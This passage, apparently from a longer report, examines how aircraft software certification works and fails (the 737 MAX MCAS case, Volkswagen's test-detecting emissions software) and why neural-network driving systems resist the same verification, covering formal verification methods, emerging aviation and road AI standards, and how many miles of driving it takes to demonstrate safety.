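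Finally, the approval applies to one design. The evidence holds only if the manufacturer builds the aircraft to that design and airlines operate and maintain it by approved procedures. If the manufacturer changes a system, it must at least assess how the change affects the original safety analysis. For a small change, the FAA may need only a short statement that the original analysis still applies, but a large change may require a new plan and new evidence.

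### The cost in money and time

All this is expensive, though it is hard to say how expensive. Rushby concludes that DO-178B removed programming defects effectively but "at great cost", and that checking compliance takes a vast amount of oversight. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called the coverage rule difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. The developers had an interest in saying so, but their complaint is plausible given how detailed the requirements and tests must be. Manufacturers do not publish the internal data that might show which objectives are worth the money.

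The standard is also slow to change. RTCA published DO-178B in 1992. A committee began revising it in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and regulators recognised the revision, DO-178C, in 2013. Rushby thinks this pace suits aircraft, whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart, better than it suits software engineering. For example, some developers wanted to replace part of the testing with mathematical proofs about their code. DO-178B allowed such alternatives in principle, but much of its wording explicitly required a "test", so developers found it difficult to get credit for proofs.

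## How certification has failed for deterministic systems

Certification can fail even when a machine's behaviour is entirely predictable. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but polluted far above the legal limit on the road. In both cases, people had written the software line by line, and it did what they had written.

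### The 737 MAX

Boeing created the MAX by fitting larger engines to an aircraft design from 1967. The design sat too low to the ground for them, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, where they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote using Boeing's internal documents.

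MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle passed a threshold, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

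The MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, for a military tanker, used at least two sensors and could act only once per activation. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of one sensor would leave the MAX vulnerable, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

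In October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high from the start. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off, and that aircraft crashed within six minutes.

### How one sensor became acceptable

MCAS could rely on one sensor and still comply on paper with the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures, because Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", two classes below catastrophic. That rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly.

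The rating dated from when MCAS was much weaker. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of regulators from nine countries and the European Union. At that rate, one activation could last:

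0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds under the old limit

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds under the new one

The movement would reach about 1.1 degrees if the pilot reacted within four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. Reaction time mattered much more after the change. Boeing asked pilots to assess the stronger version in a simulator, but it left the rating at "major". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety documents it gave the FAA.

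Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave the system out of the flight manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the change. The House investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

### Four seconds

The assumed reaction time came from FAA guidance for test flights, which commonly allows one second to recognise a fault and three seconds to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures, and traced the three-second figure to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

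Boeing's simulator tests made the task easier still. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB pointed out that the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

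Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard rating to catastrophic in case some pilots reacted too slowly. That rating would have ruled out the one-sensor design under the FAA's rule on single failures. Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but investigators found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

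In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on handling a stabiliser that moves by itself. These did not prevent a second crash. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

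### Boeing's employees as assessors

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It at first kept the safety analysis covering MCAS, but delegated the final approval late in the process. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found FAA engineers had reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. Some of them had not fully understood how it worked until then.

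Boeing's employees knew more than outsiders, as Rushby assumes in defending delegation. At least four of the authorised employees had prepared, approved or received the documents recording the ten-second reaction, yet there is no record that they passed it on. The House staff called the FAA's weak oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The more cautious Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted delegation in principle, but found that the FAA had too few experienced engineers and reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised staff.

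Boeing replies that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and described it as new. It did, but in 2013 its employees had also agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, partly to avoid extra certification work. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. The inspector general's later audit, summarised in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, also found that both sides had followed established procedures but that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS. This is more worrying than a violation, because stricter enforcement of the same procedures might have changed little.

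MCAS breached Boeing's own requirements, including one that it "shall not interfere with dive recovery". The detailed rule that programmers turned into code conflicted with this broader requirement whenever the sensor was wrong. Testing the code against the detailed rule could not have revealed the conflict.

### The reform law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' authorised staff directly. It also authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the agency's technical workforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that the Act banned undue pressure on those staff and repealed two 2018 provisions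 directing the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could.

That same month, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the earlier assumption about their reaction times had already proved wrong. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, with MCAS changed to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

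The FAA has carried out the reforms gradually. Its *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a requirement that manufacturers disclose new systems and planned changes to existing ones, and a proposed rule to make safety assessments consistent across an aircraft's systems. The agency finalized that rule in August 2024. Elias and Tang (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, still listed the certification changes among the issues Congress might want to examine.

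The law has slowed approvals. The FAA certified the smallest version, the MAX 7, in August 2026, after a delay that Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) calls significant and attributes to the post-crash requirements. The MAX 10 followed in October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) notes that this approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, airlines will have three years to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings.

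The FAA has also started delegating more again. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). These certificates cover individual aircraft leaving the factory, not new designs.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the United States, carmakers certify crash safety themselves but need a government certificate for exhaust emissions before sale. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015 by using software that recognised the official test.

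In that test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The European pattern of the time lasted 1,180 seconds and covered about 11 kilometres. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen's software identified a test from steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering is a useful clue because the steering wheel hardly moves while the car's wheels turn on the rollers. Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed the code in 2017 and found that it also compared the distance travelled since the start with stored limits for known test patterns. An ordinary journey would soon fall outside those limits.

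During a test, the car ran its full emissions treatment for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. On the road, the software made the treatment less effective, and emissions rose to up to 40 times the American limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions without seeing any code. In 2013, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both met it in laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

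The test was easy to recognise because it was the same every time, so the repeatability that the Chrysler ruling requires of safety tests can also help a manufacturer to cheat. Europe had begun developing a road test before the scandal and made one compulsory for new car models in September 2017. Testers drive for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways, with instruments measuring the exhaust. Traffic and weather make the results less consistent, so the rules first allowed diesels to emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, which is 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and later about 114, or 1.43 times the limit.

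Since September 2020, European governments have also had to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A country with a million registrations has to run only 25 tests. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Five kinds of certification failure

The two cases give a regulator five different things to look for.

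| Kind of failure | Example | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement | MCAS relied on one sensor and could act repeatedly | Working through what happens when the sensor is wrong |
| Wrong assumption about people | Pilots would respond within four seconds | Testing airline pilots with all the alarms active |
| Change after assessment | The MCAS limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | A fresh assessment of the stronger version |
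| Captured assessor | Boeing staff checked Boeing's work under pressure | A detailed review by FAA engineers |
| Product that detects its test | Volkswagen's software recognised the rollers | Measuring emissions on the road |

These failures can occur whether or not the software is deterministic. A driver can react too slowly to any kind of system, and a company can change any product after an assessment. Assessors can also come under pressure over any product, and Tesla's reported pressure on the Dutch authority over its driver-assistance system raises the same concern.

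Determinism makes a wrong requirement easier to find and correct. Investigators could read the MCAS rule, explain why it was dangerous and say what should replace it. If a trained network fails to brake for a kneeling pedestrian, there may be no written rule to correct. Written code also helps prove that a company cheated, since somebody had to write the part that recognises the test. A learned system could do unusually well on a familiar test because its training data resembled the test, without anyone intending to deceive.

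Certification therefore suits deterministic technology less fully than people often suppose, because it is much better at checking whether code meets its requirements than whether the requirements or the assumptions about users are right.

### Aviation's safety record

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that these are rare failures in a system that works very well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average in 2019 at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. For 2024, the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one in 5.8 million. A single year can mislead, and in 2025 a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260, but flying remains very safe.

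But that average is weak evidence about the safety of a newly approved design. At the 2019 rate, two fatal crashes would occur, on average, in 5 to 6 million flights. The MAX had two in its first 22 months of service, when airlines had fewer than 400 of the aircraft and had flown them on only a fraction of that many flights.

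## Why learned driving software resists the same verification

Regulators certify flight software on the assumption that engineers can specify what it should do, trace its code to that specification, describe the conditions it will operate in and keep the approved design fixed. All four assumptions hold less well for software that learns to drive from examples.

### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

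A programmer cannot use a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, such as "a person travelling on foot", because a camera produces a grid of brightness values, and nobody knows a formula that separates the grids showing a person on foot from all the others. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as a man on an electric scooter or a life-size figure printed on the side of a bus.

A gap in software design contributed to a death in March 2018, when an automated Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a marked crossing. The NTSB found that the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, but never as a pedestrian.

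Engineers can still write high-level requirements, like the one in FMVSS 127 that a car brake for a mannequin. But they cannot write the lower-level requirements that would tell a program how to recognise a person, so they train a network on examples instead. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) traces the resulting errors to three sources. The type of network may be unable to represent the right answers, the examples are only a sample of the situations the network will encounter, and training may stop before it finds the best weights.

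*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American research workshops, calls the lack of unambiguous requirements "a significant bottleneck for verification". Faster computers do not remove this bottleneck, because a tester who runs a billion images through a network still needs to know what it should have done with each. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has likewise told other regulators that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

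### Weights without requirements

The problem of tracing code to requirements is easier to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an invented network decides whether a car should brake for a shape on the road. Its inputs are the brightness of the shape's upper half, a, and of its lower half, b, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Training has produced these formulas:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

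h₂ = max(0, a − b)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 45

The car brakes if y is above zero. The neurons h₁ and h₂ each add or subtract their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. For a person in a light jacket and grey trousers, a = 60 and b = 40, so y is 100 − 20 − 45 = 35 and the car brakes. If the same person wears dark trousers, b is 20, so y is 80 − 40 − 45 = −5 and the car does not brake.

A reviewer can read every symbol in these formulas but cannot say which requirement the number 45 fulfils. Because the network has only two neurons, some algebra shows what it does. Whenever the upper half is at least as bright as the lower half, y equals 2b − 45, so the car brakes only if the lower half is brighter than 22.5, a rule nobody wrote or would have approved. No such shortcut exists for a network with millions of weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne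 Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that engineers cannot in practice map trained weights to specific functions, and that a network therefore cannot meet DO-178C's objectives for tracing requirements.

Code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. In flight software, a line of code that the tests never run may reveal a missing requirement. But a network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which testing one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

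Some researchers measure test coverage by counting activated neurons instead of lines of code. In the small network, the person in grey trousers activates both neurons, so one successful test achieves full coverage and misses the fault. The person in dark trousers activates the same two neurons, so even testing every combination of active and inactive neurons might miss the fault, because the network can give right and wrong answers within one combination.

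### Unfamiliar roads and retrained networks

Aircraft makers can design for the range of conditions in the flight manual. A carmaker can also state where its system should work, for example on motorways in daylight, but that description leaves out most of what a camera may record there. If engineers collected the small network's training pictures in summer, those pictures might not include dark winter clothing. Topcu and colleagues stress that a safety argument holds only in its assumed context, while an autonomous machine's surroundings can change abruptly.

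In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report several of these difficulties in a trial certification of a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. The network's performance fell when they added noise or varied the surroundings. Some training pictures lacked records of the light or weather, which made it harder to judge what the data covered. In later monitoring, they found vehicles and conditions that the data had not represented.

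A neural network normally produces an answer even for an unfamiliar image. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) shows that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores. A threshold strict enough to catch most unfamiliar scenes would then also reject many ordinary ones.

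Suppose the maker of the small network learns about the dark trousers and retrains it, and training changes the 45 to 35:

| Shape on the road | a | b | y before retraining | y after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in grey trousers | 60 | 40 | 35 (brakes) | 45 (brakes) |
| Person in dark trousers | 60 | 20 | −5 (drives on) | 5 (brakes) |
| Shadow | 20 | 20 | −5 (drives on) | 5 (brakes) |

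Retraining a network to brake for a pedestrian in dark trousers whom it had missed could also make it brake for a shadow. In a conventional program, an engineer could add a rule for dark trousers and show which other parts of the program it leaves unchanged. A network uses the same weights for every image, so correcting one case can alter its response to others that nobody was considering. Old test results are therefore only weak evidence about the new version, which matters for a product that receives frequent over-the-air updates.

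### Randomness is not the main trouble

Delseny and colleagues describe learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic", meaning that chance plays a part in them. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European aviation standards committee, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". These descriptions are largely true of training, which usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

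But a regulator would approve a finished network whose weights no longer change. The same committee takes this view in its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), which treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

The two-neuron network contains no randomness, and before retraining it misses the person in dark trousers every time. An inspector could run that picture a million times, get −5 each time and learn nothing about how the network handles other clothes. Repeatability does not supply a missing specification, but it does help after a crash, because investigators can replay the recorded inputs and trace the cause, as Topcu and colleagues point out.

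Chance still matters, because nobody can predict which images a car's cameras will capture on the road. A claim that a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 depends as much on which pedestrians the car encounters as on the network, and a maker can support it only with statistics.

### Proving something about every input in a range

A test checks one input. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a whole range of inputs together, so it might seem to solve the problem of having too many pictures to test. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the original two-neuron network brakes for the person in grey trousers even if each brightness is off by up to 10 points. Then a lies between 50 and 70, and b between 30 and 50. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries these ranges through the network one step at a time:

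| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = max(0, a + b) | 50 + 30 = 80 | 70 + 50 = 120 |
| h₂ = max(0, a − b) | 50 − 50 = 0 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| y = h₁ − h₂ − 45 | 80 − 40 − 45 = −5 | 120 − 0 − 45 = 75 |

The lower bound for y is negative, so the proof fails. The method calculated that bound by combining the lowest h₁, which needs a = 50, with the highest h₂, which needs a = 70. Because a cannot have both values at once, the negative bound does not mean that the car might drive on.

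The engineer can get tighter bounds by splitting the range of a at 60 and treating each half separately:

a from 50 to 60: the lowest y is 80 − 30 − 45 = 5

a from 60 to 70: the lowest y is 90 − 40 − 45 = 5

Both lower bounds are positive, so the car brakes for every combination in the original range, including values no tester would think to try. If the engineer instead allowed errors of 20 points, splitting the range could never produce a proof, because the range would include the dark trousers. A good verification program would find that case and report it as a counterexample.

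Verifying larger networks takes many more splits. If a network has 300 neurons and each can be active or inactive, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Much of the research is on ruling out most of these without examining them one by one.

### From ACAS Xu to the competitions of 2025 and 2026

The best-known early success in verifying neural networks was Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2017. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons, took five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong turn to the right.

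Reluplex split a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. This allowed Katz and colleagues to prove, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Reluplex also found counterexamples to some properties and timed out on others.

ACAS Xu suited this method unusually well. Each input had a physical meaning, so an engineer could write "close and approaching from the left" as ranges of distance and angle. The networks also had a table of right answers to copy. A driving network that works from camera images has no such table, and no range of pixel values corresponds to "a child is about to step off the kerb".

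Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest that runs competing tools on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Recent contests have included problems on ACAS Xu, traffic-sign recognition and an image classifier with about 138 million weights. One of the strongest tools, α,β-CROWN, also computes bounds and splits cases, but it tracks how different neurons depend on the same inputs, which avoids much of the looseness in the interval example. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh contest for July 2026 in Lisbon.

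Verification of image networks usually aims to prove robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer when the pixels of one picture change slightly. If each pixel in a 100 by 100 greyscale image can shift by up to 2 of its 256 shades, one proof covers 5^10,000 images, or about 10^6,990. That is far more than anyone could test, but only about one in 10^17,093 of all possible images of that size.

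That fraction makes the proof look worse than it is, because most possible images are meaningless noise. A more serious limitation is that the proof does not cover a second photograph of the same pedestrian taken from a step to the left, which will usually differ by much more than 2 shades in many pixels. The proof also relies on a person having labelled the original picture correctly, so a network that wrongly treats a pedestrian as a shadow could be proved to repeat that mistake on every image within 2 shades of the original.

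Even perfect recognition would not prove that a car drives safely, because the car must also choose actions, which change what the camera records next. Some researchers therefore verify the network together with a mathematical model of the machine it controls. Four tools took part in a friendly competition on this task in 2026, and past problems in that series include an adaptive cruise control that must keep its distance from the car ahead. Verifying such a system is closer to proving safe driving, but the controller receives distance and speed as numbers, so the result does not establish whether a camera would have measured them correctly.

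### What aviation standards would accept

Standards bodies have mostly responded by asking for evidence about data and training instead of code. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a W-shaped development process. Engineers define what the network is for, collect and check the data, train the network and verify it. They then install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the installed version may behave differently.

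EASA proposed rules along these lines in November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency, a developer would have to define where the system will operate and show that separate sets of training and test data represent those conditions. It would also have to test the network's robustness and monitor its performance in service. The network could not keep learning during flight, and the rules would at first limit how much safety could depend on it.

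The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) issued draft technical guidance that extends to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present.

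The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. If regulators applied that test strictly, they would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that EASA sets objectives but offers little guidance on turning assumptions about a system's surroundings into evidence about its network.

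The FAA has moved more slowly towards detailed rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and favours gradual adoption, starting with low-risk uses. Staff at both agencies follow the work of a joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, which has been writing a standard for learned components since 2019.

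That standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, remains a draft. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and SAE International and EUROCAE limit the standard to cases where a failure would require Level C or below.

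This limit would exclude much of what driving software does. Under the FAA's severity classes, a failure that kills a pedestrian would be at least hazardous and so require Level B. A maker could argue for a lower level if something else reliably caught the error, as in Durand and colleagues' sample landing system, where other equipment monitors the runway detector. A car could use radar or laser measurements to stop for anything solid, without deciding whether it is a person. That design seems promising, although it would produce its own false alarms and would not help with decisions such as when to give way. In a driver-assistance system, the maker may instead count on the driver to catch the error, but a driver is a much less predictable safeguard.

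### Existing rules for low-criticality uses

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that existing rules already allow developers to use a trained network for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. They treat the network as a detailed, low-level requirement for the code. DO-178C does not require developers to trace or verify such requirements at Level D, which covers these functions, so the unexplained weights are not an obstacle. Developers write the higher-level requirements in ordinary language and test against them as usual. The argument applies only to networks that do not change in use.

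This is a convincing reading of the standard, but it works because Level D requires little scrutiny of a program's internals, so it cannot extend far into the stricter levels. Sridhar and colleagues think the existing objectives omit too much even at Level D, including checks on the data and on how performance changes in service. They propose a score out of 100 that combines automated tests with human reviews. A single score is easy to use, but a high mark for documentation could partly offset a low one for robustness, which would be hard to justify in a system that protects lives.

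### Standards for road vehicles

Two voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply more directly to cars. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Makers who follow it must test the conditions they know can trigger such failures, search for others, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

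ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. It calls for evidence about data selection, training, testing and monitoring after release, which the maker should combine into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO must review within three years and can keep for no more than six.

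Unlike the aviation draft, neither road standard excludes the most dangerous functions. Both are based on the premise that engineers cannot list every situation in advance, so they suit driving better. But neither sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, so each maker has to choose a rate and collect enough evidence to support it.

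## How much driving it takes to show that a system is safe

A long record without a serious crash is the most direct evidence that a car drives safely. A maker can feasibly drive enough miles to show how its cars compare with human drivers on common events such as minor crashes. Deaths are so rare that it would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars cause no more of them than human drivers do.

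### The rule of three

Suppose an event such as an injury crash happens at an average rate of r per kilometre driven. If the events happen independently, the probability of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). At a rate of one per million kilometres, a car has a 37% chance of completing a million kilometres without an event and a 5% chance of completing 3 million.

An inspector can use this in reverse. After 3 million kilometres without an event, a rate above one per million is hard to believe, because such a car would get that far less than 5% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate that solves:

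e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The chance that this car's rate is below 3/n also depends on what the inspector knew about the car beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. If one event occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the maker needs roughly 60% more driving to support the same claim.

The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. Both assumptions may fail if the first snowfall causes errors in every car at once, in which case a summer without events is poor evidence that the system is safe in winter. The test roads also have to resemble the roads where customers will drive.

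The software must also stay the same, because a fix can create new faults, as it did in the retrained two-neuron network. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) see a long run without failure as the only way to gain high confidence in a repaired program. On a strict reading, every over-the-air update therefore resets n to zero.

### A billion hours of flight software

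Even deterministic software can have a failure rate, because chance decides which inputs it receives.

Engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show that flight software fails no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies of it at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

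Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program received one input a day and testers could try an input every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test would last about 16 months. For a flight-control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second, the same calculation gives 1.14 million years. Testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

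Extrapolating from progress in removing bugs doesn't avoid the need for impractically long tests. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair but on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

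### 275 million miles without a death

The standard for cars is much easier to meet. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which at 25 mph is about one death in 3.7 million hours. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they match that rate. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. Driving day and night at 25 mph, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

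Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for less serious events and for more demanding claims, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
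| The cars are safer than human drivers, if they are in fact 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance a maker's cars would have to drive for an 80% chance of proving the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, proving that they had a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles.

The figure of 275 million miles is the lowest of those for deaths, but even a good car would often fail to drive that far without a death. A car as safe as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of doing so. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have about a 75% chance. A regulator that required such a record before sale would therefore keep many safe cars off the road.

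The safety record of human drivers, which the cars must match, also keeps changing. American road deaths per mile, for example, have fallen over the long term. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish before release whether the cars were safe, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

### What the Dutch figures can support

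The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD Supervised after an assessment that used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe, according to the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. After a parliamentary debate in June 2026, the RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

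For comparison, road crashes killed 745 people in the Netherlands in 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*. Motor vehicles travelled about 134 billion kilometres that year, according to CEIC's *Netherlands Road Traffic and Road Accident Fatalities*, which republishes official data. Dividing deaths by distance gives 5.6 deaths per billion kilometres.

| Distance without an event | Upper limit per billion km | Deaths expected at the Dutch average |
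|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million km | 1,667 | 0.01 |
| 24 million km | 125 | 0.13 |
| 540 million km | 5.6 | 3 |

The pre-approval driving could rule out only a rate above 1.7 events per million kilometres, about 300 times the average death rate. Even 24 million kilometres can rule out only a rate above 22 times the average. Ordinary Dutch traffic would cover that distance without a death about seven times in eight, so the record is very weak evidence about deaths, though it is good evidence against a gross fault.

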